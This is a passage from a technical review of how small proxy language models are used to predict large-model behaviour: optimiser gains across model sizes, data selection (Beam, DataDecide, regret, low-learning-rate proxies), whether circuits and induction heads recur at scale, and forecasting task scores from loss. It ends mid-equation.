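A change that helps at every model size is more useful than one whose advantage shrinks as models grow. Wen and colleagues, whose optimiser study Allen-Zhu cites in arguing against poorly tuned baselines, also measured how gains change with model size. They tuned AdamW and ten newer optimisers separately. They defined each newer optimiser's speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the number the newer optimiser used.

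Correcting only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. Several inventors had claimed gains of that size for their new methods. The best optimisers, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW at 130 million parameters, about 1.3 times as fast at 300 to 520 million, and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Muon also no longer improved the average benchmark score at 1.2 billion parameters.

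Factors other than model size also change the ranking. Muon did best with the usual 20 tokens per parameter, but with at least eight times as much text, the optimisers Soap and Kron tended to overtake it. In a separate comparison, Semenov and colleagues ranked Muon below two other methods, probably in part because they used much smaller batches. The ranking can also change late in a run, as the learning rate falls.

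Wen and colleagues fitted scaling laws for AdamW and Muon to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. The two curves are nearly equal, and a model of that size is about six times as large as any they trained, so small errors in the fit could reverse the prediction. The developers of Kimi K2, a far larger model, chose a variant of Muon, which is some evidence against the prediction.

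## Choosing training data with small proxy models

Scaling laws and tuning rules usually assume a fixed training text, so developers choose the text separately. A developer usually trains one small model on a sample of each candidate dataset, ranks the datasets by how well these models do, and trains the large target model on the top-ranked one. The candidates are often versions of the same web text with stricter or looser filters, or mixtures with different shares of code and science. The procedure works if the best dataset for the small model is also the best, or nearly the best, for the large one.

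### How Reflection AI chose data for Beam

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company tested changes to the pretraining data for Beam, a mixture-of-experts language model with 501 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. Reflection AI tried each proposed change on a series of models with roughly 0.3 to 6 billion active parameters, and calculated how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. If a run of $10^{20}$ operations reaches a loss that the old recipe's scaling law predicts for $1.35\times10^{20}$, the compute efficiency of the change is 1.35. The company ignored differences below 5%, which could be noise, and found little signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters.

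Test runs also have to repeat their data as often as the final run does. Reflection AI trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which only 13.7 trillion were unique. A test run with 1% as many tokens would normally use only fresh text, so it would not show any harm from repetition. Reflection AI therefore shrank every source in proportion to the length of the test run. If the final run uses a source of 1 trillion tokens twice, the 1% test run uses 10 billion tokens from that source twice.

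The best choice still changed with size. Reflection AI divided its English web text into twenty quality tiers and tested how many to keep, since a stricter filter leaves better text but less of it. Keeping the top three tiers worked best at the smallest size tested, and the top six at the largest. The company kept nine because the final run would be much longer than any of the tests. Ranking the options only at the smallest size would probably have led to too strict a filter.

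Pretraining was followed by midtraining, a shorter stage on more specialised text such as science and programming. The team tested new sources for this stage one at a time, with smaller models and shorter runs. Half of each test mixture came from the mixture used in the previous large run and half from the new source. The old half was the same in every test, so the team could compare sources and see whether any damaged existing abilities. But a source that fills half of a test mixture may supply only a few per cent of the final one, where its effect could be quite different.

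The test runs were deterministic, so repeating one exactly gave the same result. When the loss or the gradient spiked, engineers could trace the spike to particular batches and read the text. They found corrupted documents, broken formatting and excessive repetition, and wrote filters to remove them. Measuring how much a result depends on chance still requires runs with several different seeds.

Beam's final loss matched Reflection AI's forecast. This supports the scaling law but not the individual data choices, because the company trained the full-size model on only one mixture. Checking a choice would require training the full-size model on the rejected datasets as well.

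### Checking the choices with DataDecide

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did this for models with one billion parameters. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds. The datasets included well-known web collections, mixtures of them, and versions with different filters or with sources such as code or Reddit left out. Models trained on 100 tokens per parameter, five times the usual compute-optimal ratio, except that the second and third seeds stopped early for models smaller than one billion parameters. The project took about 820,000 hours on H100 graphics processors.

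The team ranked the datasets by the largest models' accuracy, averaged over ten multiple-choice benchmarks and the three seeds. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs that the small models put in the same order:

$$\text{decision accuracy}=\frac{\text{number of pairs }(i,j)\text{ with }(\hat y_i-\hat y_j)(y_i-y_j)>0}{\text{number of all pairs}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the large model's score after training on dataset $i$, and $\hat y_i$ is the score predicted from small models. The product is positive when the actual and predicted scores give the same order for a pair of datasets. Guessing would get half of the 300 pairs right.

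The 150-million-parameter models ranked about 80% of the dataset pairs correctly. Each of these models takes about 2% as much compute as a target model, so testing all 25 datasets takes about half the compute of one target run. Ranking accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of compute. For a given amount of compute, an unfinished run of a larger model ranked the datasets as well as a complete run of a smaller one.

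The compute needed to rank the datasets varied enormously between benchmarks. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small models using a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute ranked the datasets consistently. HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a short scene, required far more. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only unfinished runs of the target size ranked the datasets noticeably better than chance.

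### Why scaling laws did not improve the choices

Ranking at one size cannot predict a crossover, where a dataset that is worse for small models becomes better for large ones. A scaling law fitted to each dataset could. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions. The basic one predicts the loss $L$ from compute with the usual power law plus an irreducible loss, and then accuracy from loss:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(L)=\frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}}+b$$

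This S-shaped curve runs between a floor and a ceiling, and $a$, $b$, $k$ and $L_0$ are fitted constants. Other versions fixed some of the constants, left out early checkpoints, or predicted accuracy directly from compute. The best of them only matched ranking the datasets at a single model size with the same compute.

One likely reason is that fitting a law takes runs at three or more sizes and several estimated constants per dataset, and an error in any of them can reverse a close comparison. Ranking at one size needs no fitted constants. The small models may also have been tuned too poorly to give accurate laws. DataDecide set the learning rate and batch size with a formula based on model size, whereas Lourie and colleagues needed 256 configurations per size for an accurate law. The result is therefore evidence against scaling laws as people usually fit them, but perhaps not against laws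 fitted to well-tuned models.

It is also unclear how many crossovers there were to predict, because the measured trends crossed often but the team found it hard to tell real crossovers from noise. If large reversals were common, ranking at one size could hardly have reached 80%.

### Scores for models that fail the test

As Heineman and colleagues' results for bits per byte suggest, the probabilities that small models give to the answers are often more informative than their accuracy. Suppose a model trained on dataset A gives the correct answer a probability of 0.10 and the three wrong answers 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03. A model trained on dataset B gives the correct answer 0.14 and the wrong ones 0.18, 0.06 and 0.02. These are the scores under the five metrics that Magnusson and colleagues compared:

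| Metric | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Total probability of all four answers | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Correct answer's share of that total | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Lead over the likeliest wrong answer | −0.02 | −0.04 |

At most small sizes, the probability of the correct answer and the total probability of all the answers, right and wrong, led to decisions at least as good as any other metric did. A high total may mean that the model has trained on text about the right subject. Closer to the target size, accuracy and the metrics that penalise wrong answers did better. With the right metric, small models reached a decision accuracy above 80% on several benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and two sets of programming problems, using 0.01% of the target's compute.

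Because these tests still ranked the large models by accuracy, they are more convincing than Heineman and colleagues' results, which used the same metric for small and large models. On two sets of mathematics problems, however, no small-model metric predicted the accuracy ranking much better than chance. Decision accuracy exceeded 80% only when the team ranked the large models, too, by the probability they assigned to the correct answer. Models with one billion parameters solve so few of these problems that their accuracy ranking may be mostly noise.

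### Decision accuracy and regret

Decision accuracy counts every pair equally, but a developer uses only the dataset at the top of the ranking. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, therefore examines the regret of a choice, which is how much worse the target model does with the chosen dataset than with the best one:

$$\text{regret}=\max_i y_i-y_{\text{chosen}}$$

In DataDecide, the best and worst datasets differ by 7.6 percentage points in average accuracy, so this is the largest possible regret. The two measures can disagree completely:

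| Small models' ranking of the 25 datasets | Pairs in the wrong order | Decision accuracy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst dataset first, the others in the correct order | 24 of 300 | .92 | 7.6 points |
| Best dataset first, the others in reverse order | 276 of 300 | .08 | 0 |

In the first row, only the 24 pairs that include the worst dataset are wrong. Decision accuracy can therefore be .92 even when the chosen dataset is the worst one. None of the 13 smaller model sizes in DataDecide had a decision accuracy above .89.

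This is a worst case. Small models are much more likely to confuse two similar datasets than to rank the worst one first. Viola also calculated the regret that would have resulted from choosing by accuracy at each size. It was more than one point at nine of the 13 sizes. These figures treat the large models' scores as exact. The dataset with the highest measured score probably leads partly by luck, which would make regret look slightly larger than it is.

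A high correlation can be even less informative. Across all combinations of dataset and benchmark, the accuracies of the 530-million-parameter models correlated at .977 with those of the largest models. Much of this correlation arises because some benchmarks are easier than others at every model size, whatever the training data. Viola shows that a correlation of .977 would be possible even if choosing datasets by the small models' accuracies had led to the worst choice for every benchmark.

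Decision accuracy is still useful for comparing proxies. When Viola chose a dataset separately for each benchmark, model sizes that ordered more pairs correctly usually had lower regret, with a rank correlation of .82. A developer can also reduce the risk by testing the top few datasets with a larger model. In the first row of the table, testing the top two would have found the best dataset.

### When identical settings reverse the ranking

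At each size, DataDecide used the same settings for every dataset. This looks fair, but Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that it answers the wrong question. Before a large run, companies tune the learning rate and other settings to the data they have chosen. What they need is the dataset that does best with its own best settings:

$$D^*=\arg\min_D\,\min_\lambda\,\ell_{\text{val}}(D,\lambda)$$

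Here $\lambda$ stands for the settings and $\ell_{\text{val}}$ for the loss on validation text.

Wang and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter GPT-2 models on DCLM, a filtered collection of web text, and on a version of DCLM with more of the repetitive text removed. DCLM gave the lower loss and the better benchmark scores at one learning rate, but the version with less repetition did better on both at a slightly higher rate that an engineer could also reasonably have chosen.

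Tuning the small model separately for every dataset would solve the problem but takes many runs. Wang and colleagues instead recommend a very low learning rate, about 0.00001 to 0.000001, compared with the 0.0003 that people normally use for this model. The reasoning starts from the effect of a single training step on the validation loss:

$$\Delta\ell_{\text{val}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla\ell^{\top}H\,\nabla\ell$$

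The learning rate is $\eta$, $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient on the training data, and $H$ describes the curvature of the validation loss. The first term is large when a step that helps on the training data also helps on the validation text. The second term allows for curvature and grows with the square of the learning rate, so it can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, the alignment is $\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell$ and the curvature is $\nabla\ell^{\top}H\,\nabla\ell$:

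| Dataset | Alignment | Curvature | Change in loss, $\eta=0.001$ | Change in loss, $\eta=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 40 | −0.00098 | −0.012 |
| B | 0.8 | 10 | −0.00080 | −0.014 |

Dataset A is better at the low rate and B at the high one.

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about random-feature models, in which only the last layer is trained. If the model is wide enough and the learning rate low enough, two datasets will very probably rank in the same order as they would in an infinitely wide model, which stands in for a large, well-tuned network. In language models the earlier layers are trained too, so the theorem supports the method only by analogy.

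The experiments are stronger evidence. The team tuned the target models separately for each of 23 datasets, and the experiments took over 20,000 training runs, including those for the small models. At normal learning rates, the dataset rankings from three small models with 70 to 125 million parameters had correlations below .75 with GPT-2 Large's ranking. At rates below 0.0001, all three correlations exceeded .92. Rankings on most of the benchmarks also improved. If a team took only the few top-ranked datasets forward, choosing them at normal learning rates could leave validation loss more than 0.25 higher than the best dataset would give, while the very low rates kept this gap much smaller.

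At such low rates, the ranking mainly reflects how closely the training text resembles the validation text, so the choice of validation text matters a lot. The main validation text came from the Pile, a large mixed collection, and 10 of the 23 datasets were mixtures of the Pile's own sources, which probably made them easy to tell apart from the rest. This does not explain the improvement, because they were just as easy to tell apart at normal learning rates. But a comparison of similar web datasets might not reach .92. The experiments also used each text only once, so they do not show whether the method works when a model repeats its data, as Beam did.

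### Agreement across very different datasets

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, are more optimistic about small models. They trained models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten datasets and compared the small and large models' losses on six kinds of test text. The 57-million-parameter model took 175 times less compute than the largest, and its losses predicted the largest model's losses well on most of them:

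| Test text | $R^2$ across the ten training datasets |
|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | .99 |
| HellaSwag | .99 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | .97 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | .97 |
| The Pile | .89 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | .65 |

Agreement was weak on both SQuAD and TriviaQA when the small model had 40 million parameters and used 370 times less compute than the larger one. On HellaSwag, a small model's loss could be highly informative even when its accuracy was no better than guessing.

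These results are compatible with Wang and colleagues' reversal because the datasets were much less alike. They included scientific papers, books and Wikipedia, whereas the reversal involved two versions of the same web collection. $R^2$ depends on how widely the datasets are spread. Suppose a small model predicts the large model's loss with a typical error of 0.05. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5 across datasets, then

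$$R^2=\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2+0.05^2}\approx.99$$

If their standard deviation is only 0.05, the same error gives an $R^2$ of .5.

Khaddaj and colleagues also used proxies to pick individual training examples for the 760-million-parameter model. The chosen examples were much better than random ones whatever the proxy's size. But the benefit began to shrink once the proxy used only about a quarter of the target model's compute, so choosing individual examples needed a much larger proxy than comparing whole datasets did.

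### Predicting reasoning from worked solutions

Small models cannot do most reasoning tasks, but they can still assign probabilities to someone else's solution. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, used this to build a score called rBridge. A frontier model writes out its reasoning for each question, and the small model's loss on each token $t$ of that text receives a weight:

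$$-\log p_{\text{small}}(t)\times w(t)$$

The weight $w(t)$ is the frontier model's confidence in the token, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Koh and colleagues expect this weighting to emphasise steps in the reasoning over formatting. They calculate the confidence letter by letter, because the two models may divide text into tokens differently. Written-out reasoning also resembles ordinary training text more than the benchmarks' answers do, and a one-billion-parameter model's loss on it was 74.7% lower on average than on those answers.

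On DataDecide, models with 4 to 98 million parameters ranked the 25 datasets with a decision accuracy of 80.8% on two benchmarks, ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA. The score reached the same decision accuracy as other metrics with 100 to 733 times less compute.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) have since improved on this in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. Their method needs only the text of a solution, not the probabilities of a model that wrote it, so human experts can write the solutions. They calculate 80 statistics, such as how often the expert's next token is the small model's first choice, with extra weight on rare tokens. The best statistic ranked the DataDecide datasets as well as direct benchmark testing did, with about 10,000 times less compute. Because it was the best of 80, part of its advantage over the others may be luck. In a separate test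 on 18 finished models, the best single statistic had a mean rank correlation of .62 with benchmark scores when the team chose it using those same scores, and .54 when they chose it using other benchmarks.

Koh and colleagues also used a one-billion-parameter model to predict how well models with 13 and 32 billion parameters would reason. All the models trained on the same dataset, so this did not test the choice of data. Only the amount of text varied, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens. The small model's rBridge score after each amount predicted the large model's accuracy after the same amount, with an average $R^2$ of .83 to .87 and a typical error of 1.3 to 1.5 points. On one set of mathematics problems, the small model's accuracy tended to fall as the large model's rose, so rBridge was the better predictor. It could help a developer decide whether to keep training. But the score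 and the accuracy both improve as training continues, which makes a high $R^2$ easier to achieve than it would be across datasets.

The team came closer to choosing between datasets when they applied a curve fitted on one dataset to a second, using a 1-billion-parameter model to predict the results of a 7-billion-parameter model. The errors were small, but one extra dataset is too few to show how often the method would rank datasets correctly.

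The studies' figures are hard to compare because each relates a different measurement to a different result:

| Study | Measured on the small model | Predicted for the large model | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnusson and colleagues | accuracy or answer probabilities | accuracy at 1 billion parameters, same settings for all data | 25 datasets |
| Wang and colleagues | validation loss at a very low learning rate | results at up to 1 billion parameters, tuned for each dataset | 23 datasets |
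| Khaddaj and colleagues | test loss | test loss at 760 million parameters | 10 very different datasets |
| Koh and colleagues, ranking | weighted loss on worked solutions | accuracy at about 1 billion parameters | 25 datasets |
| Koh and colleagues, large models | weighted loss on worked solutions | accuracy at 13 and 32 billion parameters | amount of text from one dataset |

Small models can thus predict loss closely across books, scientific papers and encyclopedias but still rank two filters for the same web pages incorrectly. All the comparisons of many datasets stop at about one billion parameters. The best web filter in Reflection AI's tests was different for the smallest and largest models, so a developer planning a much larger run has good reason to compare datasets at several model sizes.

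## Whether internal mechanisms recur in larger models

A small model can pick the right training data without resembling the large model inside, but an explanation of its mechanisms needs that resemblance. Take a model that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A larger model could match it in four respects, and each needs its own evidence:

| What recurs | Example | Evidence needed |
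|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | both models answer "Mary" | the same test on both models |
| Algorithm | both detect the repeated name and copy the other one | interventions showing that each step affects the answer in both |
| Components | heads with matching roles and connections do the work | a way to match heads between models, and repeated runs of one size for comparison |
| Timing | both learn the task after 5 billion tokens | closely spaced checkpoints of both runs |

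Repeated runs matter because a different seed can put the same mechanism in a different layer, so a change of layer between two model sizes may have nothing to do with size. Comparisons of when a mechanism forms also need to specify whether time is measured in tokens or as a fraction of the run, since two billion tokens is 0.7% of a Pythia run but about 0.01% of a run of 15 trillion tokens.

### Circuits in Pythia

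Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough test, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They measured behaviour in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and looked for circuits in the six models from 70 million to 2.8 billion, at all 154 checkpoints. One of their four tasks was the sentence about John and Mary. In the others, the model had to choose a pronoun that fits a name, make a verb agree with its subject, or complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

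They found each circuit in four steps:

1. Pair every prompt with a corrupted one that calls for a different answer, such as the same sentence with Mary giving the drink.
2. Use gradients to estimate how much the answer would change if each connection between components carried its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Keep the connections with the largest effects, and run the model with corrupted values on all the others.
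4. Search for the smallest set that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance, using no more than 5% of all connections.

All the models except the smallest reached about the same final performance on each task, but larger models did not always learn faster. On the name task, the learning curves of the 6.9-billion and 12-billion-parameter models were more like that of the 160-million-parameter model than those of the models in between.

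The timing was also similar. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, emerged between 2 and 8 billion. Every Pythia model trains on the same text in the same order, so the data may explain much of this similarity. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) provides some evidence from other models. It reports that induction and previous-token heads formed within the first 0.3–2% of training tokens in three models of about a billion parameters with different designs.

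Tigges and colleagues followed the algorithm through training only for the name task. In the first step, induction heads detect the name that occurs twice, with help from duplicate-token heads at most sizes. A second group of heads passes this information on, which steers the name-mover heads away from the repeated name. The name-mover heads then copy the other name, while copy-suppression heads make the repeated one less likely. To check a step, the team compared two effects on the answer:

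$$\text{share explained}=\frac{\text{effect of disabling the heads assigned to the step}}{\text{effect of disabling all heads that could contribute to it}}$$

If disabling all the possible heads lowers the score by 2.0 and disabling the assigned ones lowers it by 1.4, the assigned heads' share of the effect is 70%. Once the circuit had formed, the shares were generally above 50% at the tested checkpoints, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For the last step, they were above 70%. This is good evidence that the algorithm persists, but with a share of 50%, other heads could still produce much of the effect in some other way.

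The heads themselves were much less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began moving names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Successor heads raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as 12 after 11. Near the end of training, the main successor head lost this role to a head in a much later layer. Performance barely changed, and nobody knows exactly how the model compensated.

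Circuits in the larger models changed less between checkpoints, but *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) reports that the public 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia checkpoints for steps 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000 contain identical weights. If they were already identical in 2024, some of the largest model's apparent stability is an artifact of the duplicated weights.

Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components. The correlation between model size and number of components ranged from .6 to .9 depending on the task. With six models, a correlation must be above about .81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the one for the year task is.

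### How much overlap counts as the same circuit

Researchers usually compare two circuits by their Jaccard similarity, the number of connections they share divided by the number that occur in either:

$$J=\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}$$

Two circuits of 100 connections that share 50 have 150 distinct connections between them, so their similarity is 50/150, or .33. This number is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that varying the wording, complexity or subject matter of a task produced circuits with average similarities of only .30 to .66 within a single model. A similarity of .5 between circuits from a small and a large model would therefore fall within the range found for versions of one task in the same model.

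*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports higher similarity between Llama models with 7 and 70 billion parameters than between GPT-2 and Llama. The values were .82 versus .68 for modular arithmetic, .74 versus .49 for factual questions, and .67 versus .38 for a test of ambiguous references. These numbers are not comparable with the baseline, because the researchers first matched features whose activity was correlated, so features that respond alike can count as the same wherever they are in the network. The result suggests that models from one family share more structure than models from different families, even when they differ tenfold in size.

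A stricter test is to predict the large model's circuit from the small one's. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) does this by learning which components of a larger model correspond to the important ones in a smaller model. Across two model families and six tasks, the predicted circuits often reproduced the larger model's behaviour, sometimes better than circuits found by scoring the larger model's components directly. The predictions got worse for harder pairs of models, so the correspondence is only partial.

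### Induction heads lose importance

A component can recur in larger models but matter less there. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads play a major part in in-context learning in both small and large models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this claim in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured few-shot learning by giving each model ten solved examples of a task in a prompt and having it solve an eleventh.

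A second kind of head could be responsible for this ability. Function-vector heads produce a compact summary of the task, such as "give the opposite", which can make the model perform the task even without useful examples. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer defined a task. They then replaced one head's activity $a$ with its average $\bar a$ on intact prompts, and measured how much the model's output for the correct answer $y$ improved:

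$$S=f(\tilde p\mid a:=\bar a)[y]-f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt. The team classified the 2% of heads with the highest scores as function-vector heads, and the 2% that scored highest for attention to repeated random tokens as induction heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups. However, heads in each group typically scored higher on the other group's measure than 90–95% of heads.

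Because of this correlation, ablation results can be misleading. Earlier studies, including one of a 66-billion-parameter model, found that removing induction heads harms few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt found the same, but the result changed when they spared the heads that were also strong function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of heads mattered about equally.

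The older result still has some support on the measure Olsson and colleagues used, which was the difference in loss between early and late tokens rather than few-shot performance. On that measure, removing induction heads mattered more than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though less so as size increased. Induction heads help a model use a long passage, but few-shot learning in the larger models depends mainly on other heads.

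The trend with size is hard to interpret. Function-vector scores did not rise steadily with the number of parameters, and they were highest in two Pythia models whose individual heads are unusually large. Also, two per cent of the heads amounts to one head in the smallest model and about 20 in the largest Pythia model tested.

In checkpoints from seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first behaved as induction heads, but no heads changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may perform both jobs and only appear less like induction heads as their attention becomes more varied. This second explanation fits less well with the finding that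 removing function-vector heads with little induction behaviour damages the model. Suppressing induction heads early in training would be a more direct test, which Yin and Steinhardt leave to future work.

### In-context learning can fade

Longer training can also remove a mechanism. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a task that a network could solve in two ways. Each sequence contained eight labelled images of handwritten characters and a ninth to classify. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels.

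Two tests showed whether the network was copying labels from the sequence or recalling them from training. In one, the characters were given new random labels for each sequence, so the network could succeed only by copying. In the other, no earlier image matched the ninth, so it had to rely on memory. The network first learned to copy, then gradually lost this ability as memorisation took over, and training loss fell throughout. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before copying reached its peak. Singh and colleagues trained most networks for up to 50 million steps.

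This is roughly the reverse of grokking, in which a network replaces memorised answers with a general rule. Making the network wider slowed the decline, apparently because the two mechanisms competed less for space in the residual stream, but making it deeper had no consistent effect. Using more kinds of character, or a moderately uneven mix of common and rare ones, also slowed the decline. A moderate penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline entirely.

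Large language models may be protected from losing in-context learning because natural language has many rare words and developers normally use weight decay. In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy kept rising until the end of training, which is evidence against a decline over 300 billion tokens. But the networks in the synthetic experiments also looked stable until training ran much longer. Developers who train a model far beyond the usual length have reason to test in-context learning separately, because the loss can keep falling while that ability disappears.

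### Geometry in narrow and wide models

Some researchers compare the overall arrangement of a model's internal states instead of individual heads. Xu's *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (May 2026) tested whether the distances between these states line up with the directions the readout uses to predict the next token. In seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and three models from other families, the peak alignment was 9 to 24 standard deviations stronger than for random directions.

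During training, small models with vectors of up to 1,024 numbers gradually lost the alignment in their late layers, even as their loss improved, while larger models with vectors of 2,048 or more numbers kept it. In the small models, a few dominant directions had moved away from the readout and hidden the remaining structure. When Xu removed those directions, the alignment returned.

In Pythia, the boundary lies between the models with 410 million and one billion parameters. These models differ in width, but the smaller also has more layers (24 versus 16) and trained on more than twice as many tokens per parameter. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) leaves the one-billion-parameter model out of its size comparisons, partly because it was the only one trained in a different number format.

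Xu revised the paper in November under a new title, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, and removed the claim about scale from the main text. Xu now reports that changes along the directions the readout amplifies least move the token scores less than random changes of equal length, but alter the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. For example, a tiny shift may decide between "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". The pattern held in all ten models, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters. The finding also weakens the earlier result, because two states can be close together and still lead to different predictions.

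Other geometric patterns do recur. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found the same three phases in OLMo models from 1 to 7 billion parameters and Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion. The number of dimensions in use collapsed, expanded, and then shrank again. But *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, which compares 108 models, found that batch size and weight decay strongly affect this number, so a difference between two model sizes may come from their training settings.

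Agreement between models also depends on whether the comparison covers the overall arrangement of texts or just each text's nearest neighbours. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of models had an alignment score of about .53 for the overall arrangement but only .10 for nearest neighbours.

### The gap to frontier models

The largest model in which Tigges and colleagues traced circuits has 2.8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B is about 145 times as large and was trained on 50 times as many tokens. Researchers can look for algorithms and components in its published final weights, but they need intermediate checkpoints to determine when these formed, and frontier developers keep those checkpoints private.

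Frontier models also go through long post-training on instructions, human preferences and difficult tasks, while Pythia's checkpoints cover only pretraining. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation tested at one checkpoint may fail at another checkpoint of the same model. Results on the name task suggest that a description of the algorithm is more likely than a list of heads to remain accurate after further training, but the further training in that case used the same kind of text. Post-training rewards different behaviour and could lead a model to use another algorithm.

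The choice of tasks may lead this evidence to overstate how often mechanisms recur. Comparing models of different sizes requires a task that the small model can do, and such tasks may be solvable in only a few ways. Tigges and colleagues think that harder tasks could permit more algorithms and show different trends. Abilities that appear only in large models cannot be compared this way, because small models have no circuit for them.

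Researchers also can't safely extrapolate by checking that each model resembles the next size up. The importance of induction heads for few-shot learning declined gradually as models grew, so neighbouring sizes could look alike while the smallest and largest worked differently. Developers could repeat these tests on their own checkpoints and publish the results without releasing any weights.

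## Forecasting capabilities and harmful behaviour from small models

People who build or regulate large models want to know what the next one will be able to do, even if no one can explain how. Scaling laws already forecast its average loss, but particular abilities, such as solving mathematics problems or reciting someone's medical record, are much harder to forecast.

### Why a loss forecast is not a score forecast

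The average loss covers every token in a text, while a test score usually depends on only a few. A model could lower its loss by getting better at punctuation and stock phrases without improving at algebra.

On multiple-choice tests, the score also depends on the model's loss on the wrong answers. In the format that suits small models, the answer with the lowest loss counts as the model's choice. Suppose that as a model grows, its loss on the right answer falls from 1.20 to 1.10 bits per byte, while its loss on the closest wrong answer falls from 1.25 to 1.05. The larger model now gets the question wrong, even though it predicts the right answer better than the smaller model did.

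Scores on some tasks stay at chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rise. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Tay and colleagues, made "emergent" the usual word for abilities that small models lack and larger ones have. The choice of metric may account for part of these jumps, but a developer who needs correct answers still has to forecast when the model will start giving them.

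Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often scores follow the loss. They went back to 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested models of different sizes. A task counted as predictable if its score $y$ stayed close to the curve

$$y=a\,e^{cx}+b$$

where $x$ is the model's loss on validation text and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. On a suitably stretched loss axis this is a straight line, which is easy to extend. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, met the standard. On the other 28, larger models did worse, scores rose and fell, the results were too noisy, there was no trend, or the score took off suddenly.

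The other 61% may still be predictable in principle, because a sudden rise can follow a regular S-shaped curve that is hard to extend from its flat part. The paper gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another reader might classify borderline tasks differently.

The classification also depends on how researchers run the test. CommonsenseQA had an irregular curve in Gadre and colleagues' results but a clean one for the DataDecide models, which were tested on a version with more answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in DataDecide, probably because those models covered too narrow a range of losses. For another task, the testing software listed the wrong answers as correct.

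### When equal loss means equal ability

One response is to ask when two models with the same loss can be expected to do equally well on tasks. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared over 6,000 checkpoints of models with different sizes, architectures, tokenisers and training texts. They measured task loss, the loss on the correct answer given the question. It followed the validation loss along a curve of the form

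$$L_{\text{task}}\approx K\,(L_{\text{val}}-E_{\text{val}})^{\kappa}+E_{\text{task}}$$

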